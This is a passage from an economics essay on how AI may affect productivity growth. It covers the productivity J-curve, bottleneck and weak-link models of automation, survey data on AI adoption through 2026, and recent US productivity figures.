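The procedures took 20 units of work to produce. If they lose 10% of their value each year as they go out of date, and the company still earns 10% a year on them, they bring in 4 units in the first year of use. Measured productivity falls by a tenth and then rises to a record, roughly tracing a letter J, but true productivity doesn't change. The measure is off because nobody counts the procedures as output while the ten workers are producing them in years 2 and 3, or as an asset when the company uses them in year 4.

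For an economy's growth rate, the model says that

*measured growth − true growth = m × i × (growth of the technology's capital stock − growth of investment in it)*

Here *i* is the share of output that goes into recorded investment in the technology, such as computers, and *m* is the number of unrecorded dollars invested for each recorded dollar. Suppose *i* is 2% and *m* is 4. If companies increase their investment by 20% a year in the early years while the existing stock grows by 10%, measured growth is too low by 0.8 percentage points a year. If investment growth later falls to 5% while the stock is still growing by 10%, measured growth is too high by 0.4 percentage points a year.

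The error disappears when investment and the stock grow at the same rate, even if companies are still building things that nobody records. In an earlier draft of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) expected this to roughly hold for research and development, which companies have funded steadily for decades. They thought computers and software were recent enough to cause larger errors.

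Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017, once they count the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software. Spread evenly from 1961, when their estimates begin, this correction would add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual productivity growth.

#### What the stock market can reveal

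Since nobody records the unseen investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets are worth, they may be paying for procedures, trained staff and other assets that don't appear in its accounts. The draft illustrates the method with research and development:

*market value = a × total assets + b × accumulated research spending + other factors*

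An extra dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one extra dollar of market value, as expected, while an extra dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with about two to three. The method treats the amount above one dollar as unrecorded investment and the cost of putting new assets to use.

The numbers for computers are much less certain. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of computers was associated with about $12 of market value, but the standard error was $4, so anything from about $4 to $20 is plausible. In a 2022 talk on the J-curve, Syverson said that he and his coauthors had no data on individual companies' information technology, so they tried values of $10, $5, $3 and $2. For a given path of computer spending, the correction is about nine times as large at $10 as at $2, because each recorded dollar comes with $9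 of unrecorded investment instead of $1.

Share prices can also be high for reasons unrelated to useful procedures. Investors will pay more for a company that can overcharge its customers because it has few competitors, but the model assumes that companies can't set their own prices. Investors also sometimes overvalue companies, as many did with internet companies in 1999. And well-run companies may buy more computers, so some of the value attributed to computers may come from good management. The J-curve convincingly explains how the statistics can go wrong, but the 15.9% figure is only a rough estimate of the error.

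### The end of the boom

If computers were finally raising productivity in 1995, it is strange that the gains faded after about 2004, just before smartphones and cloud computing spread. The J-curve doesn't seem to fully explain this. Even if the entire 15.9% gap had opened between 2005 and 2017, it would have added only about 1.1 points a year to growth, less than the 1.5-point fall in labor productivity growth. Some of the gap must have opened earlier, since companies were already investing heavily in computers in the 1990s.

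Robert Gordon thinks the computer boom ended because companies had already made the most valuable changes. By about 2005, most American offices had replaced typewriters and filing cabinets with networked computers, and large shops had adopted barcode scanners. Gordon doubts that later devices did as much for ordinary work. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he puts total factor productivity growth at 0.57% a year in 1970–94, 1.03% in 1994–2004 and 0.40% in 2004–14. Even the 1994–2004 rate was well below the 1.89% average for 1920–70.

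The economist John Fernald's work supports part of this account. He found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used a lot of it. We would expect this pattern if a temporary burst of gains in those industries had ended.

Syverson tested the more optimistic idea that productivity kept growing quickly but the statistics missed free digital products such as search engines and online maps. He calculated in 2017 that the slowdown had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year in output by 2015, far more than other economists' estimates of what these products were worth to their users. In his 2022 talk, he reported that productivity growth had fallen after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. His 2017 study found that the slowdown was no larger in countries where people used more information technology,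 although it should have been if unmeasured digital products were the cause.

He is less pessimistic than Gordon about what comes next. In 2013 he compared the computer era with the spread of electric motors and the internal combustion engine. American labor productivity grew slowly for about 25 years after 1890, sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed, and sped up again in the 1930s. Computers might likewise bring another surge after a pause. So a slowdown needn't be the end of a technology's effects, but one precedent is weak evidence that a second surge will follow, particularly since the 1930s surge came during the Great Depression, when many of the least efficient factories closed. By 2015 the pause after the computer boom had lasted longer than the one in the 1920s.

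### Steam, electricity and computers compared

Nicholas Crafts compared computers with steam and concluded that people had been too impatient with computers. In Kishtainy's summary, the productivity gains from information technology were unprecedented in speed and size compared with steam's early impact.

In the table, the figure for steam is Crafts's estimate for the whole British economy. The range for electricity is roughly the product of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s (just over 5% a year), electricity's estimated share of that growth (28% to a half), and manufacturing's share of the economy (about a quarter). The figure for computers is two-thirds of the one-point pickup in the late 1990s.

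| Technology | Early commercial use | Largest contribution | Wait | Points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 1712 | 1850–70 | about 140 years | 0.4 |
| Electricity in US factories | 1883 | 1920s | about 40 years | 0.4–0.7 |
| Computers in the US | 1951 | 1995–2000 | about 45 years | at least 0.7 |

The electricity figure leaves out shops, homes and power stations, and the computer figure leaves out whatever computers were already contributing before 1995. So computers at their peak probably had a larger effect than steam did at its peak, but the table isn't enough to tell whether their effect was also larger than electricity's.

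How quickly computers raised productivity, compared with earlier technologies, also depends on when one starts counting. Computers took much less time than steam, even if one dates steam from Watt's patent of 1769. They took no less time than electricity if one counts from the first commercial computers, but much less if one counts from the first microprocessor in 1971, which led to machines that small offices could afford.

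Kishtainy concludes from the comparison that society has become better at using new technologies. That may be true, but computers also improved much faster than steam engines did. Oliner and Sichel's figures show the quality-adjusted price of computers falling by between 11% and 19% a year from 1970 to 1993. At those rates, a price drops by 80% in about nine to fifteen years. The coal consumption of steam engines took more than half a century to fall by nearly as much. If faster technical progress explains the shorter wait, a technology that improves even more quickly than computers could have its main effect sooner, even if organizations have become no better at adapting.

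Steam's contribution stayed at or above 0.2 points a year from 1830 to 1910, while the computer boom lasted only about ten years. By the end of 2004, Americans were producing about 14% more per hour than they would have if labor productivity had kept growing at its 1974–94 rate. If computers were responsible for two-thirds of that gain, as Oliner and Sichel estimated for the late 1990s, they raised output per hour by about 9%.

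Labor productivity growth nearly doubled around 1995, although computers had been getting steadily cheaper and better for decades. By the definition used for growth rates, this was a discontinuity, but a moderate one, since few people would say that the American economy of 2004 was unrecognizable to someone from 1994. It was still much larger than the effect some economists expect from AI. By Gordon's figures, the boom left total factor productivity almost 5% above its earlier trend after ten years. Even if computers caused only two-thirds of that, their effect was more than four times the 0.66% that Acemoglu predicts for AI over a similar period.

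## Whether bottlenecks limit AI's effect or postpone it

Computers have improved by far more than the economy has grown. An office computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but office workers are not 100 million times more productive, as the economist Charles Jones remarks, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Slow reorganization explains some of the gap. Another explanation is that most work needs things besides computation, and these became bottlenecks that limited total output however fast the computers ran.

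AI could run into the same problem. But a bottleneck lasts only until someone finds a way around it, and AI may eventually be able to do the tasks that hold it back.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose a product requires ten tasks of one hour each, and doing more of one task can't make up for less of another. Economists say that such tasks are needed in fixed proportions. If machines take over five of the tasks at no cost, and workers move to the other five, each product takes five hours of labor instead of ten and output per worker doubles. In general, when a share *f* of the work becomes costless,

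*output per worker = 1 / (1 − f)*

as a multiple of its original level. The table shows what happens if machines take over another 1% of the original work every year.

| Year | Share automated | Output per worker | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 80 | 80% | 5 | 5% |
| 90 | 90% | 10 | 11% |
| 98 | 98% | 50 | 100% |
| 99 | 99% | 100 | no limit |

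In this example, output per worker takes 50 years to double, then rises tenfold between years 90 and 99. Growth accelerates even though automation never speeds up, because each newly automated task is a larger fraction of the work people still have to do.

The acceleration disappears if the remaining tasks keep getting harder to automate. If machines instead take over 2% of the *remaining* work each year, output per worker grows by about 2% a year indefinitely. Machines do half the work after 34 years, 90% after 114 and 99% after 228.

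The formula also assumes that workers can move to the remaining tasks. If software did all of a hospital's paperwork and the clerks couldn't become nurses, the hospital would save on wages but couldn't treat more patients. The clerks would add to the economy's output only once they found other useful work.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot in an electric motor factory that took over the soldering of motor cables from a worker who also ran a dipping machine and inspected finished motors. This stage could then handle 81% to 99% more motors. But it had taken only 319 of the roughly 3,200 seconds needed to make a motor, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5%. Even if the stage had become instantaneous, the gain would have been only 11%.

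### What could remain a bottleneck

Some tasks may need people for a long time. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) suggests three examples: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, and running a kindergarten class. If 5% of work always needed people, the fixed-proportions formula would cap output per worker at 20 times its original level. An economy could grow quickly for decades before getting close to that limit.

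Laws can also require a person to do a task. If a licensed doctor has to sign every prescription, a better model doesn't remove that step. But a legislature could remove it in a day, so a legal bottleneck can disappear much more suddenly than a technical one.

Physical inputs are harder to change. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that the fastest computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants became only modestly more efficient. The laws of thermodynamics limit how much of a fuel's heat a power plant can turn into electricity. Greater intelligence would not change that limit, but it could help people build more power plants or find cheaper sources of energy.

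#### Baumol's cost disease

Spending also shifts toward whatever remains scarce. When productivity rises quickly in one industry and slowly in another, the slow industry becomes relatively expensive and takes up more of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

In a hypothetical economy, half of workers write software and half care for elderly people, and customers always want the two services in the same proportion. If programmers become ten times as productive, some of them can move into care, and the economy produces 82% more of both services. Care then employs 91% of workers. If programmers become ten times as productive again, output rises by only another 9%, because so few programmers are left to move into care.

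Something similar seems to have happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, households also spend many times more on housing, health care or restaurant meals than on computers and software.

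### How much weak links slow growth

In real production, tasks are rarely needed in fixed proportions. A company with cheap software can use more of it and somewhat fewer managers. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the proportions are fixed. Below one, every task is essential, meaning that no amount of the other tasks can make up for having none of it. Economists call such tasks "weak links".

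Aghion and colleagues assume an elasticity below one and let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In their main simulation, growth settles at about 2% a year, even though machines end up doing nearly everything. Labor still receives about two-thirds of income because the few remaining human tasks are so valuable. Aghion and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than to make a forecast, but the simulation does show that steady growth is compatible with almost complete automation.

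They also consider whether growth could explode, with output rising toward infinity in a finite time. This requires machines to do every task if the elasticity is below one, but automating enough of them can be sufficient if it is exactly one. Even full automation might not be enough if new ideas get harder to find. AI might be better than people at searching for ideas. They compare it to a better fisherman, who still can't change what is in the pond.

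#### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Jones and Tonetti tried to put realistic numbers into a similar model. They use an elasticity of 0.3, partly because most studies find that machines and workers are hard to substitute for one another. Their simplest exercise asks what would happen if some work became infinitely productive while everything else, including where people work, stayed the same:

*output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))*

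Here *s* is that work's share of GDP, *σ* is the elasticity, and output is a multiple of its original level.

| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive labor (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The surprisingly small gain of 19% from unlimited thinking depends heavily on the assumption that nobody changes jobs. If the cognitive workers, who make up half of all labor in this example, moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. Many would do worse in their new jobs, as an accountant might as an electrician, so the gain would probably be between these figures, at least until businesses had time to build more equipment. How well people can retrain therefore affects total output as well as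 the workers themselves.

Jones and Tonetti also applied the model to the past, estimating that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell from 67% to 19%, which in the fixed-proportions formula would multiply output per worker by about 3.5. They also estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would have been lost, however much the machines improved.

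These estimates have a weak foundation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement" and also test the case where automation was half as fast. In that case, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

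| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the earlier trend | infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

A real economy would run short of something before income became infinite, so the equations no longer describe one at that point. The faster simulation also overestimates early growth. It has income per person growing by more than 4% a year from 2020, but total output in US private business outside farming grew by 2.6% in 2025. If AI does bring growth like this, it will probably arrive later than these dates.

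The slower simulation is less reassuring than it looks. In both, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti calculate how strong this feedback is with a ratio that is approximately

*(people's rate of improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth*

Growth eventually explodes if the ratio is above one. In private business, people improve by 0.5% a year, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year and output grows by 3% a year, so the ratio is about 0.98. An automation rate of 1.75% would raise it to 1, and ChatGPT's estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.7% from 1.75%. The model supports a forecast of slow acceleration over the next few decades better than it supports the claim that growth will never explode.

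Jones and Tonetti also consider three outcomes for the last tasks: machines eventually do all of them, approach that point without reaching it, or never do about 3% of them. When AI follows the pattern of private business, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Modest growth over the next decade or two would therefore be poor evidence about whether bottlenecks will limit AI's effect or only postpone it.

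### Weak links within a job

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although most of the shuttle worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring. In this theory, the qualities of different tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who does several tasks and can spend more time on some when machines take over the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model. If a worker with *h* hours divides them evenly among *n* tasks, and quality is *a* times the hours spent on a task, then output is

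*(a × h / n)ⁿ*

If machines do *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, output becomes

*θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

Consider a job with five tasks, each of which the worker originally does at a quality of 1. If machines do three of them at the same quality, the worker can spend two and a half times as long on each of the other two. Output rises from 1 to 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25. Suppose each machine costs 1.6 units of output.

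| Tasks automated | Output | Gain in output | Cost of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

In one example, automating one task loses money, but automating three together is profitable. If the machines were only 95% as good as the worker, no number of them would be worth buying. A small improvement in quality can therefore take a company from automating nothing to automating most of a job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that companies may have to automate tasks in bundles, even when the technology improves smoothly.

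The gains in this example are unrealistically large, because spending twice as long on a task rarely makes the result twice as good. But there is still a reason to buy the machines together as long as each one makes the others more valuable. This is another way steady progress can have sudden effects, besides the threshold model, in which users adopt a technology at about the same time because they have similar needs.

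Partial automation can also raise a worker's pay, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb argue that common measures of a job's "exposure" to AI leave out this effect because they add up the job's tasks as if they were independent, so they overstate how many workers AI will displace. Many forecasts of AI's effect, including Acemoglu's, rely on these measures.

Automating the last task, however, lets the company do without the worker. Imas argues that companies therefore have more reason to automate jobs with few distinct tasks. A long-haul truck driver mostly drives, while a management consultant analyzes data, writes presentations and reassures clients. By the usual measures the consultant's job is more exposed to AI, but Imas thinks the driver's may be at greater risk. A reader commenting on the essay inferred that workers in complex jobs like the consultant's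 could become more and more valuable until machines can do everything, and then lose their jobs abruptly.

Other models also predict that the first steps of automation will bring little benefit. *Workflows and Automation*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, assumes that doing one task makes a person better at related ones. An analyst who lets AI gather all the data, for example, might stop noticing when a figure looks wrong. Workers may therefore keep doing tasks that a machine could do until machines can handle the whole group of related tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) considers "chains" of neighboring steps that AI completes without a person in between, and finds that improvements in AI's quality can have disproportionate effects. If a person has to check a report after each of four steps, making one step reliable saves at most one check,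 but making all four reliable could leave only a final check.

### When the bottleneck moves

If bottlenecks work this way, speeding up one part of a process should cause work to pile up at the next. Science may be an early example. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science and says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. This is a judgment by people who work on AI, not a measurement. Computers can check many mathematical proofs but can't shorten the time patients take to recover, so how long such a bottleneck lasts will also vary by field.

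More science can get done even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that used to have ten ideas a month and test eight might now have thirty and test ten. Its backlog would grow faster, but it would also test more ideas, and perhaps better ones if it chose well.

The fixed-proportions formula gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose AI saves scientists eight hours of a 40-hour week. If they spend those eight hours on the remaining tasks and have enough equipment, they can do a quarter more research. If they have to wait for a microscope or a clinical trial, the gain will be smaller until someone builds more microscopes or runs trials faster.

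Bottlenecks also attract effort. When slow testing holds research back, a faster test is worth more than another way to generate ideas, so funders and companies have a reason to work on one. They may not succeed, but their added effort makes history a poor guide to how long a task will remain hard to automate. Few people may have tried to automate a task when it was a small part of the work, but they have much more reason to try once it is nearly all that is left.

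### How long the last tasks will take

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Both sides can accept the formulas above but disagree about how long the weak links will last. Many economists expect some essential tasks to resist automation for decades, which would keep growth moderate even if AI did everything else. AI optimists expect machines to take over the last tasks soon after the rest, so the slow early phase would be short.

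In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For instance, computers can solve equations extremely quickly, but people still decide which equations to solve. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees about how much growth will be constrained. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

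Restrepo (2025) studies the long run, assuming that artificial general intelligence can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Output then grows in line with computing power, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. People may keep some supplementary work. For example, audiences might always insist on human actors, but the economy could still produce more food, houses and medicine. So a job that people will always do limits growth only if the rest of the economy can't expand without it.

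Restrepo's conclusion assumes that AI can do every kind of work, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whom Nottingham quotes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, say this depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, AI can eventually reach it, but otherwise some tasks will always be beyond what machines can do.

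The evidence favors the optimists more for text-based work than for physical work. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that few text tasks will remain beyond AI for decades just because they are long, although some users will wait for very high reliability before adopting it. In the motor factory, the soldering robot needed help only twice in 324 operations. But it did the same job at the same bench each time, whereas an electrician rewiring old houses works in different conditions on every job.

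If AI learned to do all cognitive work but people still did the physical work, the 62% of American workers whom Korinek and colleagues count as cognitive could move into the remaining jobs. If they all did and had enough equipment, output per worker would rise to about 2.6 times its original level under the fixed-proportions formula. That would be growth of about 5% a year over 20 years, or about 2.4% a year over 40. This calculation is rough, since many cognitive jobs include physical or personal tasks and many people couldn't easily switch. Still, a lasting bottleneck could prevent an economic explosion and allow a gain hundreds of times larger than Acemoglu's 0.66%.

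Weak links offer much less protection against harm, because causing damage may require only one step to fail, while a useful product needs every essential step to work. Charles Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. That person wouldn't need the AI to be good at nursing or construction, so the risks from AI could arrive well before most of its economic benefits.

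## How fast AI is spreading and what it has done to productivity so far

According to one survey, most American adults now use generative AI, but workers used it in only about one working hour in twenty in August 2026. AI seems to be spreading faster than almost any earlier technology when measured by the share of adults who use it, though its spread seems to have barely started when measured by working hours.

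### From trying AI to working with it

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and found that 40% of adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2024) reports that only a quarter of people who used AI at work on a given day used it for more than an hour.

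The three economists have since raised these estimates. A later draft of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gave a range of 1% to 5% of work hours. The journal version, published in 2026, gives 1% to 7% for late 2024 and estimates that 45% of adults used AI then. The original range, which people still quote, was probably too low.

The survey has continued, and the table shows its results for workers. The 2024 and spring 2026 figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The August figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The last row is the hours saved divided by the share of workers who use AI.

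| | Summer 2024 | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Workers who used it in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | – |
| Work hours in which they used it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Hours saved per user | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The share of adults who use AI, at work or elsewhere, reached 60.8% in August, while use at work was almost five percentage points lower than in the spring. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a fall that large in a survey of this size, but this is only one reading. Use at work also dipped in late 2024, then rose for six quarters in a row.

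The last row is more surprising because the average user still saves about 5% of working time, even though AI models improved enormously between 2024 and 2026. Nearly all the growth in total time saved came from new users. These new users may have less use for AI and pull down the average, or people may not count work that an AI agent does while they do something else. The figures also rely on workers' guesses about how long a job would have taken without AI. Still, the average should have risen if better models were transforming the work of people who already used AI.

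Surveys give different figures for how many people use AI because they cover different groups and use different questions. A technology industry association found that 75% of adults had tried generative AI and 30% used it every day (Wham, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*). A study involving the polling company Gallup found that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). That is well below the 39% in the table, so differences of a few points between surveys mean little.

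AI use is also spread thinly. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But only 40% of occupations, and less than 3% of job tasks, have at least half of workers using it. People doing very similar work differ a great deal in whether they use AI, according to the underlying paper by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026).

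### What businesses report

The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and this change in wording raised the share to about 18%.

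On the new question, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Most of the rise came after early May, since the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% up to then. The wording changed again on October 19, when the Bureau began calling the technology "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). More businesses then answered that they did not know whether they used it, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The early October figure is therefore the last one that is easy to compare with earlier months.

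A count of businesses gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using it. Workers also use AI at firms that have no plans to adopt it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18% of firms and 41% of workers were using AI at the end of 2025.

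*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to large organizations, which are better evidence than survey answers. The researchers all work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. The amount of text the product generated for customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew almost fourfold among organizations that had signed up by June 2025, so about half the total growth came from existing customers using it more. The amount of text is a crude measure, because a model that writes longer answers raises it even if the answers are no more useful.

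The same study found that AI had spread to many kinds of work without taking over any of them. More than half of active users used it for documents or technical writing, and many also used it for research, planning, legal work or data analysis. The public companies that had adopted AI were larger, with a median of 2,934 employees compared with 424 at companies that hadn't. They had also spent more on research and administration before adopting it, as one would expect if AI needs complementary investment.

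There is much less evidence that firms have reorganized. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly through subscriptions. The typical firm had bought little new equipment per worker. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent AI users in a Gallup survey spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how they worked with colleagues.

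### Is AI spreading faster than computers did?

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared how quickly people adopted generative AI, the PC and the internet, counting from the first mass-market product. Their starting points were the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the release of the IBM PC in August 1981 and the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995. About 40% of adults used generative AI within two years, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three.

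At work, the adoption rates were much closer in the first version of the study, with 28% of workers using AI after two years and 25% using PCs after three. The economists described the two as similar. With revised data, they now find that AI spread faster at work too. According to Harvard University's tracker, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took.

Critics can reasonably object to the starting dates, but AI still spread much faster than personal computers if one dates AI from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and personal computers from the Apple II in 1977. On those dates, AI took about six years to reach that level and computers took about fifteen.

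A better objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that the comparison ignores cost and hours of use. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, and a company that bought one usually had a use in mind, whereas anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free. AI has spread quickly partly because people already had the computers and internet connections needed to use it. AI has reached people faster than computers or the internet did, but we don't know whether people use it for more of their working time than they used computers at the same stage.

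How AI adoption compares with PC adoption affects how long a delay in productivity gains would be normal. Measured by years since launch, AI in late 2026 is where the PC was in 1985, a decade before American productivity growth picked up. Measured by the share of workers using it, AI is where the PC was in about 1992, only three years before the pickup. We can't tell from one precedent which measure to use, but weak productivity figures wouldn't be unusual by either.

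### The productivity figures for 2026

Labor productivity in US business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau first reported 3.6% and raised the figure on December 8.

An annual rate is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept up the same pace. The actual increase over the three months was about 1.2%. Productivity grew 2.4% over the whole year to the third quarter, which implies an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the previous three quarters. One strong quarter after three ordinary ones could be the start of faster growth, but quarterly figures vary too much to tell yet.

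The revision shows how uncertain such figures are. The Bureau originally estimated productivity growth over the year at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). New output data raised that estimate by 0.3 percentage points, more than four times what Acemoglu expects AI to add in a year. The estimate of economic growth for the quarter rose at the same time, from 3.4% to 4.3% (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*).

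Economists prefer to compare whole business cycles, which average out booms and slumps.

| Period | Labor productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

Productivity growth has clearly improved on the previous cycle, but it has only returned to the long-run average and is still below the 2.8% of the computer boom. AI can't explain all of the improvement, which began before ChatGPT came out nearly halfway through this cycle. If productivity had grown at 1.5% a year since 2019, it would now be about 5% lower. Even if workers had turned every hour they say AI saves them into extra output, that would explain only about two-fifths of that difference.

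#### What else moves the figures

Building AI affects the statistics differently from using it. A company that designs and sells expensive AI chips produces a lot of output with few hours of work, so a boom in chip sales raises measured productivity even if the buyers never do anything useful with them. Data centers also raise labor productivity by adding capital per worker. But the time employees spend working out how to use AI lowers measured productivity, as in the productivity J-curve.

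In the third quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours didn't change. Mutikani suggests that rising productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. But slow hiring could instead be raising productivity. If managers don't trust a rise in sales to last, they ask existing staff to do more and put off hiring. Output per hour then rises for a while, whether or not anyone uses AI, and falls back when hiring resumes.

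The business cycle can also change who is working. Productivity jumped in 2020 partly because the pandemic had put many low-paid service workers out of work, which raised the average output of those who remained without making anyone better at their job.

Official measures of productivity disagree, though one might expect them to agree if AI were already driving it. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 5.0% in corporations outside finance but fell 0.1% in manufacturing. AI could have contributed to the large corporate increase, but an average over so many industries can't show what caused it. Studies of particular firms and workers are more informative.

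### What happened inside firms

The clearest evidence that AI can lower productivity before raising it comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues working with the Census Bureau, compares thousands of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. These firms used AI for tasks such as inspecting parts and predicting machine failures, so the study provides little evidence about chatbots.

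In a simple comparison, firms that adopted AI became about 1.3 percentage points less productive. Firms that expect to gain most tend to adopt first, and an adjustment meant to correct for this raised the estimated loss to as much as 60 points. Few factories would survive a loss that large, so it is hard to believe as a typical effect. The method probably magnifies the effect on a small group of firms. The finding that productivity fell is more credible, because adopters also accumulated more half-finished goods, a sign that production was being disrupted.

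Older businesses lost the most. About a third of their losses was associated with abandoning established management practices, such as tracking production targets. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later, as the J-curve model predicts, but only among those that survived. The early losses among adopters seem to reflect real damage to production, whereas those in the model exist only in the statistics.

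The best evidence on chatbots comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and programming. They linked the answers from late 2023 and 2024 to government records, then compared changes in earnings and hours between users and nonusers, and between workplaces that encouraged AI use and those that didn't.

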